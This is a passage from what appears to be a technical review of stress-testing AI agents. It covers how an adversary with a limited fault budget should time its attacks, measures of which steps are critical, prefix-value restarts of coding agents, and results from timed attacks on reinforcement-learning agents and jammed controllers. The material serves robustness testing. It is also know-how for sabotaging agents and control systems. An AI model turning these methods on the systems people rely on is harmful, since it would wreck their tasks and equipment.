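The estimate of contamination has to exclude steps that use the corrupted value. If the booking agent chooses an unaffordable hotel because the fault changed the flight price to €240, its reasoning from that price is still correct. If it also misspells the passenger's name more often than usual, the fault has affected its general reliability. Correcting the price removes the cause of the hotel error but may not stop the misspellings. The tester should also record r separately for each step after the fault, because a single average would hide a decline like the one *MarkovSim* suggests.

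## Theory: how an adversary with a limited budget should time its faults

The theory of which steps to choose when only one or two faults can be injected into a run comes mostly from research on attacks. In it, an *adversary* tries to lower the agent's success, and its *budget* is the maximum number of faults it may inject in one trajectory. A tester looking for an agent's weakest points faces the same problem.

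### The timing problem

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out the problem for agents that play video games from the screen image. At step t, the adversary can add a small disturbance δ_t to the image s_t. The variable b_t is 1 if it does so and 0 if it leaves the image alone, so the agent sees s_t + b_t δ_t. In an episode of L steps, the adversary chooses every b_t and δ_t to minimise the agent's expected total reward, subject to

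b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where Γ is the budget. Each b_t has two possible values, so there are 2^L schedules before the budget rules any out, or about a million for the 20-step booking task. A budget of two leaves only 211 of them, but the adversary must also decide what each fault does, and the best fault at step 18 may depend on how the agent responded to one at step 2. Lin and colleagues considered the full problem too hard to solve and used a rule of thumb instead. Their adversary attacks whenever the agent's preference for its favourite action over its least favourite reaches a fixed threshold.

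Scoring each step separately can miss the best schedule because faults interact. The lookup at step 18 can correct a false fare from step 2. A false fare only at step 18 comes after the agent has planned the trip around the true price, so the total still fits the customer's limit. Changing both lookups hides the true price until after the payment. Conversely, a second fault adds nothing if the first has already made the task impossible.

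*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways for an adversary to spend a limited budget. The budget capped the total size of changes to the agent's actions. One adversary divided it evenly and chose each change without planning later ones. The other simulated the next 5 or 10 steps, divided the same budget unevenly among them, and planned again after each step. Planning ahead generally did more damage. In a simulated moon landing, it helped most when the budget was small.

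### Adding the budget to the state

An adversary can plan ahead by treating the attack as its own Markov decision process, as McMahan and colleagues do. To limit the number of faults, it adds the number it has left, d, to the state. Let V_t(s, d) be the agent's chance of completing the task from state s at step t if the adversary uses its d remaining faults as well as possible. Then

V_t(s, d) = min { E[V_{t+1}(s′, d) | no fault], min_f E[V_{t+1}(s′, d − 1) | fault f] }

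This is a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The first term is the agent's chance of success if the adversary saves its fault, and the second is the chance if the adversary injects the most harmful fault f now. When d is 0, only the first term remains. After the last step, V is 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't, so the adversary can calculate V backwards from the end. With one fault left, the adversary should inject it now if that would do more expected damage than saving it.

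Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, derived a similar equation for the defender, an agent that must withstand a limited number of departures from normal conditions, such as storms on a helicopter's route. In their equation, the agent also chooses an action at each step, picking the one whose worst-case outcome is best. They assume that the agent learns of each departure after it happens, which is true of a timeout but not of a wrong fare that looks plausible.

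They also distinguish adversaries that decide during the run from those that decide beforehand. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the adversary may disturb only one of them. The first kind of adversary can wait and disturb whichever state the agent reaches, but the second may pick the state that the agent never visits, much as some of Kraishan's scheduled faults never reached the agent. Against the first kind, an agent can find its best policy by working backwards. Against the second, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

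The same paper offers a way to choose the budget. If faults occur independently and a run contains m of them on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ their number is no more than

m + ⅓ ln(1/δ) × (1 + √(1 + 18m/ln(1/δ)))

For 20 steps with a 10% fault rate, m is 2, and setting δ to 5% gives a limit of 6.6. An exact calculation shows that a budget of four faults is enough for 95% of such runs.

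Saving a fault makes sense only if the unused budget carries over. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes the remaining budget in the state when it must last for the whole run, but not when it refills at every step. Even with a refill, the adversary still considers the later consequences of each fault. An adversary limited to two faults per run must therefore also decide whether to use a fault now or save it, which isn't necessary with a limit of one fault per call.

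### One fault in four steps

In a small example, the adversary may inject one fault into a four-step task. The damage a fault would do at each step is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The adversary sees each step's number before deciding whether to inject the fault there, but cannot return to an earlier step. This is a version of Moser's problem, which *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (Gnedin, 2026) states as a search for the smallest number instead of the largest.

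The solution works backwards. At step 4, the adversary should accept any damage, which averages 0.5. At step 3, it should therefore use the fault only if the damage exceeds 0.5. More generally, let v be the damage it can expect from waiting. The current draw falls below v with probability v, in which case the adversary waits. Otherwise it uses the fault, and the damage averages (1 + v)/2. Before it sees the draw, its expected damage is

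v × v + (1 − v) × (1 + v)/2 = (1 + v²)/2

Starting from v = 0.5, this gives 0.625 and 0.695, the thresholds for steps 2 and 1, and then 0.742, the expected damage for the whole task. A fault at a randomly chosen step does 0.5 damage on average, and an adversary that could see the damage at all four steps in advance would average 0.8.

| Step | Use the fault if damage exceeds | Chance that the fault falls here | Average damage when it does |
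|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.695 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 26% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 22% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 22% | 0.5 |

All four steps are equally vulnerable, but the adversary injects its fault at step 1 more often than at step 4, and faults at step 1 do more damage. The adversary is selective early on because it still has other chances, but at step 4 it must accept whatever damage the fault would do. In very long tasks of this kind, as Gnedin notes, the adversary injects its fault on average a third of the way through. Someone reading a log of an optimal adversary's faults could therefore wrongly conclude that early steps are more vulnerable than late ones.

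Longer tasks give the adversary more chances to find a vulnerable step. With 20 steps, the expected damage rises to 0.92, while injecting a fault at a random step still gives 0.5.

An adversary with two faults should be less selective than one with a single fault. If the damage from the two faults adds up, the threshold at step 1 falls from 0.695 to 0.5. The adversary should also be less selective when the run might end early, because waiting may forfeit the fault. With a 10% chance that the run ends after each step, the first threshold for a single fault falls to 0.58. *Full information problem with random horizon* (Entwistle and Sofronov, 2025) works out examples that combine several choices with a random number of steps.

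A constant threshold, like the one Lin and colleagues use, does a little worse in the four-step task. The best constant is about 0.53, which gives an expected damage of 0.70. In 8% of runs no step reaches this threshold, so the fault goes unused.

### Good timing with the wrong fault

In the four-step example, the adversary knows how much damage its fault would do. An adversary using a rule of thumb has to guess, and it may also choose a poor fault. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) proves that some common kinds of attack exclude the best attack in some environments.

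The first proof concerns adversaries that disturb every observation. In a small grid world, the routes to the best and worst outcomes share a move. The adversary should leave the agent alone at that point, but an attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action interferes with the shared move.

In the second proof, the adversary can choose which steps to attack, but it still pushes the agent away from its preferred action without considering where the new action leads. At a junction in another grid, the agent's preferred action is to move right, towards a reward of 1, and this attack can only make it move down. A different route leads to a penalty of −1. No matter when this adversary attacks, the agent's expected reward from the junction never falls below 0, whereas the best adversary can reduce it to −1.

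These proofs show that such environments exist, but not how common they are or how much a rule of thumb usually loses. The second proof depends on the content of the attack as well as its timing. If the booking agent always retries after a timeout and the retry works, no schedule of timeouts can do as much damage as two well-placed false prices. So an experiment that varies the timing of one fault type finds the best time only for that type.

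### Faults that come in groups

The models so far allow the adversary to inject unrelated faults at neighbouring steps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that real disturbances often persist. Wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment rarely blows hard to the northwest at the next. Their *temporally coupled* adversary has to satisfy two limits:

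‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

Here p_t is the disturbance at step t. The first limit is on its size, and the second is on how much it can change between steps. Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so a disturbance needs at least five steps to grow from zero to full size. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

Adding a limit can't help an adversary that already finds the best attack, because it only removes options. But an adversary that learns by trial and error may miss the best attack in a large set and find it in a smaller one. Liang and colleagues say this is why coupling can make an adversary stronger in practice. For tool calls, the natural equivalent of coupling is an outage that affects several calls in a row.

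A result from control engineering gives another reason to group faults. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, study an adversary that jams the link between a controller and a machine, such as a pendulum or a small drone. During a jam, the machine keeps applying the last command it received. A number V measures how far the machine is from its balanced position, and the machine crashes if V gets too large. Each jammed time step multiplies V by at most G², where G is greater than 1 and depends on the machine. Each pause of length τ_j, during which the controller works normally, multiplies V by at most e^(−λτ_j), which is less than 1. After N jammed steps and M pauses,

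V ≤ V₀ × G^(2N) × e^(−λτ₁) × … × e^(−λτ_M)

Jams contribute the same factor to the bound in any order, but every pause reduces it, so the bound is largest when all the jams are consecutive. Haroon and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results for simpler controllers.

The calculation finds the schedule with the highest certified upper limit on V under a simplified model of the machine, which may not be the schedule that does the most damage. For the pendulum, the formula implies that fewer than 9 jammed steps cannot cause a crash from a typical starting position, but in simulation it took 30 consecutive jammed steps to crash at least 95% of runs. Still, when Haroon and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard controller, on two of the three machines it jammed in one unbroken block from the start.

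For a language-model agent, this suggests injecting a second fault before the agent has recovered from the first. But faults close together are also easier to notice. After three failed lookups in a row, the booking agent may try another source, whereas it may just retry after each one if the failures are spread out.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Most of these adversaries have information that a tester of language-model agents lacks. Lin and colleagues' rule uses the agent's action probabilities, and Lee and colleagues' planning adversary needs the agent's network and a copy of its environment. McMahan and colleagues show that an adversary can instead learn by attacking the same agent repeatedly. But a language model's context rarely repeats exactly, so the adversary can't learn a separate value for every state.

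A tester can estimate a fault's damage directly by running the task with and without it, but this takes many runs. Estimating one success rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take 96 runs. Testing one fault type at each of 20 steps, plus a clean baseline, would take about 2,000 runs for a single task. Testing every pair of steps would take another 18,000.

Imperfect estimates can still be useful. If the adversary in the four-step example sees the true damage half the time and an unrelated random number otherwise, the same thresholds give an expected damage of 0.62. The gain over choosing a step at random is half what it would be with perfect estimates.

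The adversary may not need numerical estimates. Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution*, study a rule that uses only how each value ranks among those seen so far. For many distributions, including the uniform one, the rule's relative shortfall from the best value in the sequence approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. In the four-step task, an adversary could let step 1 pass, then use its fault at the first step that looks more vulnerable than step 1, or at step 4 if none does, and its expected damage would be 0.625. A tester might be able to rank steps this way by judging how much later work depends on each tool call.

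The adversary gains from waiting only if a fault does more damage at some steps than at others. If a careless agent is equally vulnerable throughout a run, every schedule does the same damage.

In training, the agent's weak points also change as it learns, so the adversary must keep updating its estimates. It needs an objective that favours faults the agent survives only some of the time. With one fault per run, the adversary could maximise p(1 − p) instead of damage, where p is the agent's chance of completing the task after the fault. This score is highest when p is one half. The adversary can still work backwards to decide whether to use the fault now or wait.

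## Measurements of how much depends on a single step

An adversary who can inject only one fault needs to know which steps are vulnerable. Reinforcement learning research has several measures of *criticality*, or how much the expected outcome depends on what happens at a given step. Most use the *action value* Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. If the booking agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Q is its chance of completing the task after that action.

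### Measures based on the policy and on action values

Lin and colleagues define the preference that triggers their attack as

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples from the video game Pong, the ball is close to the agent's paddle at frame 84, and a disturbance there makes the agent move the wrong way and miss. At frame 25 the ball is far away, the agent has no strong preference, and the same kind of disturbance changes nothing. For agents that learn action values instead of probabilities, Lin and colleagues first convert each value Q into a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where the *temperature* T controls how strongly differences in value affect the probabilities.

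Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) propose two measures in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. One is the entropy of the policy, −Σ π ln π, which is low when the agent strongly favours a few actions. The other is the best action value minus the average action value, which is what the agent would lose by acting at random for one step.

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of Q across actions, with every action weighted equally. They derive it from the total reward R:

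Var(R) − E[Var(R | a)] = Var(E[R | a]) = Var(Q(s, a))

The left side is how much uncertainty about the outcome disappears, on average, once we know which action the agent took.

*The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) scores criticality from 0 to 1, in proportion to the variance of Q under the best policy. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same authors, allows any measure of how much the expected reward varies across actions, because they wanted people to be able to supply the scores and people often don't know the best policy.

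Three invented moments in the booking task, each with four possible actions, can be used to compare these measures. When the agent sorts the hotel list, the order hardly matters. When it pays, only one of four fares is right, and the others are non-refundable. When it fills in a form, three buttons are harmless and the fourth cancels the flight.

| | Sorting hotels | Paying | Filling in the form |
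|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 0.80, 0.79, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.80, 0, 0, 0 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0 |
| Action probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 |
| Preference gap, max π − min π | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Policy entropy (low means critical) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.14 |
| Variance of action values | 0.00005 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Best action value minus average | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

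The two policy measures give sorting and paying the same score, although a wrong choice loses at most 2 percentage points when sorting and 80 when paying. The agent is confident at both steps, but its confidence doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Huang and colleagues note that training for reward alone can produce an almost deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. They therefore trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so that the agents would be decisive only where the choice affected the reward. They still found action values more reliable than entropy.

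The variance is the same for the payment step and the form step, because one good action and three bad ones have the same spread as one bad action and three good ones. The best value minus the average differs, since a random action loses 60 points on average at the payment step and 20 at the form step. But an adversary that can force the worst action causes a loss of 80 points at either step, so the right measure depends on how the fault selects the action.

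Rare disasters are especially easy to miss. If the form had 19 harmless buttons, the variance would fall to 0.03 and a random action would lose only 4 points on average. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of a car on an empty, straight road, where most actions are harmless but a sharp turn hits a wall. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. For the four-button form, this lowers the variance from 0.12 to 0.006, because the agent almost never presses the cancel button. The weighted measure suits predicting the agent's own mistakes, but it understates the damage from a fault that forces one.

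Converting action values into preferences adds another problem, because the choice of temperature can change how the steps rank. At a temperature of 0.1, the preference gaps are 0.05 for sorting, 1.00 for paying and 0.33 for the form. At 0.01, the gap for sorting rises to 0.46 and exceeds the gap for the form, even though the action values are the same.

A neural network usually estimates the action values, and its errors can make a step look critical when it isn't. Suppose all four actions are worth 0.80, but each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best action will appear about 0.10 better than the average. An adversary that attacks the highest-scoring of 20 steps will tend to pick one with large errors, and may waste its fault on a step where the choice of action doesn't matter.

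The estimates can still be useful. Karino and colleagues tested theirs in a 121-cell maze where a column of cliffs with a single gap separated the start from the goal. The cell in the gap scored highest. They then trained agents to take the best action known so far 95% of the time in the highest-scoring tenth of states, keeping some exploration there because the estimates might be wrong. These agents learned the shortest route in a median of 6,450 steps, compared with 22,815 for ordinary training. But always labeling the top tenth of states critical marks some as critical even in a task where no choice matters.

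### Learning which actions can be random

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, argue that an agent's value function doesn't always reflect how much a state matters to the final reward. Their method trains a second network, called a mask, which either lets the agent's action through or replaces it with a different action chosen at random. If η is the expected total reward, training aims to minimise

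|η(agent with mask) − η(agent alone)|

while randomising at least a set share of the steps. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the action alone. In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball travels towards its opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. The method needs the agent's observations and actions, but not its value function or the inside of its policy network.

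A later paper by the same group, *RICE* (2024), simplifies the training by assuming that random actions are on average no better than the trained agent's own. The mask can then maximise the reward plus a bonus α for each randomised step. In the booking example, replacing a good action with a random other one loses about 1 point when sorting, 27 at the form and 80 when paying. The mask would randomise only the sorting step if α were 0.1, and also the form step if α were 0.3, because the bonus would then exceed the expected loss there.

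The mask randomises many steps in the same run, so the steps' scores depend on one another. Suppose either of the booking agent's two fare lookups is enough to catch a wrong price. Randomising only one does no harm, but randomising both can ruin the booking. The mask would therefore protect one lookup, perhaps chosen arbitrarily, and mark the other as unimportant.

A learned mask can also find steps that predict the outcome without affecting it. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict the total reward from a video of a run, and a mask to keep as few frames as possible without spoiling the prediction. The method doesn't need the agent's actions. But the mask could keep a refusal from the airline at step 20 because it predicts failure very well, and injecting a fault there would achieve nothing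 because the booking has already failed.

### Choices and disturbances

A step can be critical because the agent's choice affects the outcome or because a disturbance would, and these are not always the same steps. Spielberg and Azaria describe a game in which the agent fires a single bullet at a moving target. They assign a criticality of 1 to every state before the shot and 0 to every state after it, when the agent's actions no longer have an effect. But if a tester could deflect the bullet in flight, those later states would be good places to inject a fault.

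Measures based on action values are therefore best suited to action faults. If an observation fault replaces the true observation o with a false one o†, the cost to an agent that acts only on its latest observation is

Σ [π(o, a) − π(o†, a)] × Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions. If the false observation leaves the action probabilities unchanged, the cost is zero even at the payment step.

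The harm done by a fault in the environment is the drop in the agent's expected reward from the original state to the altered one. If the last seat on the flight sells while the agent is sorting hotels, its chance of success might fall from 80% to 30%, even though the variance of action values at that step is almost zero.

### Prefix values for language-model agents

These formulas are hard to apply to language-model agents. An action is a piece of text, so there is no short list of actions to average over, and the least likely text always has a probability near zero. Entropy partly reflects the many ways to word the same command. Most of these agents also have no value function. A tester can instead restart the agent many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds.

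Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for failed runs of coding agents. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, and B the maximum number of steps. The *prefix value* is

V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, with B − t steps left)

and the drop at step t is

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

The drops in a failed run add up to the agent's original chance of success. If the agent completes a task half the time, the drops in a failed run total 50 percentage points, and the curve of V shows the steps where they occurred. A negative drop means the agent partly recovered at that step.

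A drop measures what the agent lost at a step, not what a fault could make it lose there. If the booking agent pays for the right fare, as it nearly always does, V hardly changes at step 19, but a fault there could lower V by 80 points. To measure that damage, a tester has to restart the agent from the same point with and without the fault. Shen and colleagues injected no faults, but their experiment shows how well restarts work and how many resources they use.

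Shen and colleagues ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to fix a real software bug and the project's tests check the fix. Each run could last up to 100 steps. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. They used only the 21 tasks with two to six successes, because a failure is most informative when the agent could easily have succeeded.

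To restart a run in the middle, they re-executed its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checked each output and the resulting files. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. They discarded the rest, often because a command printed random values. From each saved point, the agent received its original history and continued with new random sampling.

They first ran eight continuations at points five or ten steps apart. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 points, they tested steps in between, then raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32. They later repeated the study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B:

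| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over all tasks | 68% | 34% |
| Failed runs with a prefix-value curve | 47 | 60 |
| Continuations | 15,576 | 20,720 |
| Runs with one dominant drop | 17 | 20 |
| Runs with a more gradual loss | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the largest drop, as a share of the run | 0.28 | 0.27 |

A drop counts as dominant if it makes up at least half of the total drop in a smoothed version of the curve. Most runs had no dominant drop, so there would often be no single step to identify as the cause of the failure. The largest drop usually came early. For the larger model, it came at or before the agent's first code change in 35 of 47 runs.

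Part of the measured loss comes from the shrinking step limit. When Shen and colleagues gave every continuation the full 100 steps, the largest drop moved later in four of ten runs of the larger model and in all ten runs of the smaller one. Among the smaller model's ordinary continuations, 58% ran out of steps.

### Sampling error and cost

In one run, the agent was trying to fix the spacing of subfigures in a plotting library. It read the relevant code at step 5, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the problem lay in a different part of the library and searched for that part instead. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. The agent had committed to the wrong explanation, although the search itself was harmless.

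To see how certain this drop is, we can calculate a 95% *Wilson interval*, which works better for small samples than the usual margin of error. With n continuations, an observed success rate p̂ and z = 1.96, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

At step 5, p̂ is 9/32, or 0.281, and z²/n is 0.120. The interval is therefore (0.341 ± 0.167)/1.120, which runs from 16% to 45%. At step 6 it runs from 0% to 11%. The intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real, but combining them puts its size between about 12 and 45 points. With only eight continuations at each step, two successes at step 5 would give 7% to 59% and none at step 6 would give 0% to 32%, so it would be unclear whether the success rate had changed.

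Detecting smaller drops takes far more runs. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 36 continuations on each side of the drop. A fall from 50% to 40% requires about 385 on each side. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations for an entire curve. When they simulated their procedure on curves whose largest drop they knew, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

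### The point of no return

The *point of no return* is easier to establish than the largest drop. Shen and colleagues define it as the earliest step from which the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 15%. With 24 continuations per step, a step qualifies only if all of them fail, which puts the limit at 10%. A single success raises it above 15%.

All 47 runs of the larger model had a point of no return, at a median of six steps after the largest drop. An agent past this point may still succeed up to 15% of the time, and another agent might do better, so the name is stronger than the definition. In two runs, the point of no return was step 0, before the agent had done anything. The agent had originally solved each of those tasks in 2 of 8 attempts. When Shen and colleagues reran the tasks from the start, it solved one task in 0 of 24 attempts and the other in 1 of 16.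 The original successes were probably lucky, and nothing irreversible had happened in either run.

### What the curves show about labelled mistakes

Many studies locate failures by asking a person or a language model to mark the first mistake. Shen and colleagues asked four judge models to do this for the same 47 runs, then tested each marked step by running at least 16 continuations from before it and at least 16 from after it. The agent's measured success rate did not drop at 66% of the 162 labelled steps, or at 63% of those in the smaller model's runs. In the plotting example, three judges marked step 17, where the agent stated its wrong explanation in full. The fourth marked a passing test at step 49, when the agent already had almost no chance of success.

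Sixteen continuations per estimate are too few to show that an individual label is wrong. When the true success rate is around 40%, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 17 points, so a real drop of 10 points could easily be missed. The overall pattern is more convincing, since only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested showed a drop of 20 points or more. The labels still contain some information, because the steps marked by the two best judges, together with the steps on either side, accounted for 16% of the total loss, compared with 4% around a randomly chosen step.

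Shen and colleagues also tested the curves more practically, by restarting tasks from scratch. They looked for the first step at which restarting with only the remaining steps would raise the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points over continuing. They found such a step in 30 of the 47 runs and carried out eight real restarts for each. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. They calculated that restarting at the steps the judges marked as mistakes would have lowered overall success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges also marked mistakes in runs that went on to succeed.

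A tester can use the same method to compare early and late faults fairly. A fault can't lower the chance of success by more than the prefix value V at the point where it is injected, so it can do almost no measurable damage after the point of no return. If V is 80% at the early fault and 30% at the late one, the early fault can do more damage. Injecting both at points with similar prefix values removes that difference.

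## Experiments with timed attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

If some steps matter much more than others, an adversary that can find them should need only a few faults. Researchers have tested this mostly on agents trained by reinforcement learning to play video games or control simulated machines. In most of these experiments, the fault is a small change to the agent's observation, such as altered pixels, calculated to make the agent choose a different action.

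### Fixed rules for choosing the moment

Lin and colleagues tested their preference rule on five Atari games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. At each chosen step, they altered the image so that the agent would take its least preferred action. They varied the threshold and found that they had to attack an average of 25% of steps to lower the score as much as attacking every step did.

So three quarters of the attacks were unnecessary, but this doesn't show that the rule's choice of steps mattered. Lin and colleagues compared their attack with one on every step, not with one on a random quarter of the steps. If a few mistakes anywhere are enough to ruin a game, random timing might have worked as well.

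*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared two ways of timing a similar number of attacks on an agent playing Pong. In the first, the adversary attacked only when the agent's estimate of its future reward exceeded a threshold, because the agent is then likely to be close to scoring. This took about 120 attacks per game and did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, which took about 125.

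The two schedules had nearly the same number of attacks, but the attacks were spaced differently. An agent's estimate of its future reward tends to stay high for several frames, so the threshold rule probably attacked groups of neighbouring frames, while the regular schedule left nine clean frames between attacks. In another test, Kos and Song calculated a new disturbance every tenth frame and kept applying it until the next one. This did as much damage as calculating a new one for every frame. The threshold rule's advantage may therefore come partly from disturbing several frames in a row.

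### Predicting or learning the moment

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed two attacks that look further ahead. For the *critical point attack*, the adversary first trains a model to predict how the environment will respond to each action. At every step, it then does the following:

1. It predicts the state a few steps ahead if it leaves the agent alone.
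2. It predicts the state that would follow each possible sequence of forced actions.
3. It scores both states with a hand-written measure of danger, such as a car's distance from the centre of the road.
4. It attacks if the difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise repeats the calculation at the next step.

In the TORCS driving simulator, the adversary considered 200 steering angles at each step and looked three steps ahead. It correctly predicted 81.5% of the time whether an attack would cause a crash. One forced action was enough to cause a crash, and the adversary usually chose a moment near a corner, where the car was unstable. The preference rule often attacked on a straight stretch instead. The agent strongly preferred one action there because it could earn a lot of reward, but a wrong action was easier to correct.

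The second method, the *antagonist attack*, needs no measure of danger. A separate network learns when to attack and which action to force, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Sun and colleagues capped it at between one and five attacks. The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed to defeat the agent or greatly reduce its reward:

| Task | Preference rule | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
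|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS driving | about 80 | 1 | not tested |
| Inverted pendulum | not applicable | not tested | 2 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | not applicable | not tested | 1 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | not applicable | not tested | 5 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | not applicable | not tested | 3 |

The preference rule doesn't apply to the last four tasks because their actions are continuous forces rather than items on a list.

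The Atari counts look far better than the 25% that Lin and colleagues found, but they cover much shorter stretches of play. In Pong, the preference rule's six steps were 9% of the total, which implies a stretch of about 67 steps. It is fairer to compare the critical point attack's two steps with the preference rule's six. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the critical point attack also chooses the most harmful action and the preference rule always forces the least preferred one.

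Sun and colleagues did not test the same number of attacks at random steps. If one bad action can topple the hopping robot at almost any moment, the count of 1 reflects how easily the robot falls more than how well the adversary timed its attack. The antagonist observes only the current state, not the number of attacks it has left, so it can't become more or less selective as its budget runs down, as the best policy for a limited budget would.

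### Coordinating attacks instead of choosing moments

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, attack every step and make each disturbance depend on the earlier ones. Their network takes as input the recent states, actions and disturbances over windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps. It favours disturbances with a high *advantage*, meaning those expected to do more harm than is typical in that situation.

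They also retested the preference rule. The table gives the range of average scores in Breakout for agents trained by four different methods. In one set of tests the adversary had full access to the agent's network, and in the other it had to design its attacks on a substitute agent:

| Attack | Score with full access | Score with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 356–427 | 356–427 |
| Every step, each disturbance separate | 34–41 | 118–130 |
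| Preference rule | 44–58 | 68–70 |
| Every step, advantage-based | 6–8 | 20–28 |

With full access to the agent, attacking selected steps did somewhat less damage than attacking every step. With only a substitute, attacking selected steps did more damage, despite involving fewer attacks. Extra attacks can occasionally help an agent, but what each attack tries to make the agent do may matter more. The attack on every step pushes the agent away from its best action, while the preference rule, as Lin and colleagues designed it, pushes the agent toward its worst action.

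The advantage-based attack did the most damage with a substitute. It also did the most damage with full access, except against one of the four agents, where one other method matched it. These results show that coordinating faults can be more effective than spacing them out, but not which steps to choose when only two are allowed.

### Learning when to jam a controller

Haroon and colleagues, whose bound on consecutive jams appeared earlier, let an adversary learn both when to jam a controller and for how long. At each decision it could let the next command through or block the link for one to eight ticks of 0.04 or 0.05 seconds. The adversary's reward at each decision was

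±1 + V/V_scale − w(τ̄/τ_max)² + 100 if the machine crashes

V is the distance from balance used in that bound, and V_scale is a constant for each machine. The first term is +1 if V has risen since the last decision and −1 if it hasn't. The third term penalises long jams, where τ̄ is a moving average of recent jam lengths, τ_max is the longest jam allowed and w sets the size of the penalty. A crash bonus of 1,000 would have matched the controller's penalty for crashing, but it would have been so much larger than the jamming penalty that the adversary would have had little reason to jam sparingly.

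The three simulated machines were an inverted pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each had one standard controller, which sent a command at every tick, and three *self-timed* controllers, which had learned how long to wait between commands. Haroon and colleagues compared the learned adversary with two simpler ones. The periodic adversary jammed for four ticks at every other decision. The greedy adversary simulated one tick ahead and jammed for eight ticks whenever V would rise.

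The learned adversary crashed every machine with every controller in all test episodes. The periodic one crashed the pendulum under its standard controller in only 3% of episodes, and never crashed the cart under its standard controller. The greedy one crashed the drone under its standard controller in 58%. The next table shows the average seconds of jamming in episodes that ended in a crash. It includes only the self-timed controller with the strongest incentive to send commands rarely:

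| Machine and controller | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, standard | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Pendulum, self-timed | 2.57 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Cart and pole, standard | no crashes | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Cart and pole, self-timed | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Drone, standard | 1.99 | 2.07 | 0.76 |
| Drone, self-timed | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 |

On the pendulum, the learned attack was more reliable than the greedy one but no shorter. The largest reduction in jamming time was on the drone, which can crash by tilting or by drifting sideways or vertically too far. Against the drone's other two self-timed controllers, however, the learned adversary needed 1.07 and 1.24 seconds of jamming, while the periodic adversary needed only 0.60 and 0.64 because its bursts happened to match the controllers' rhythm.

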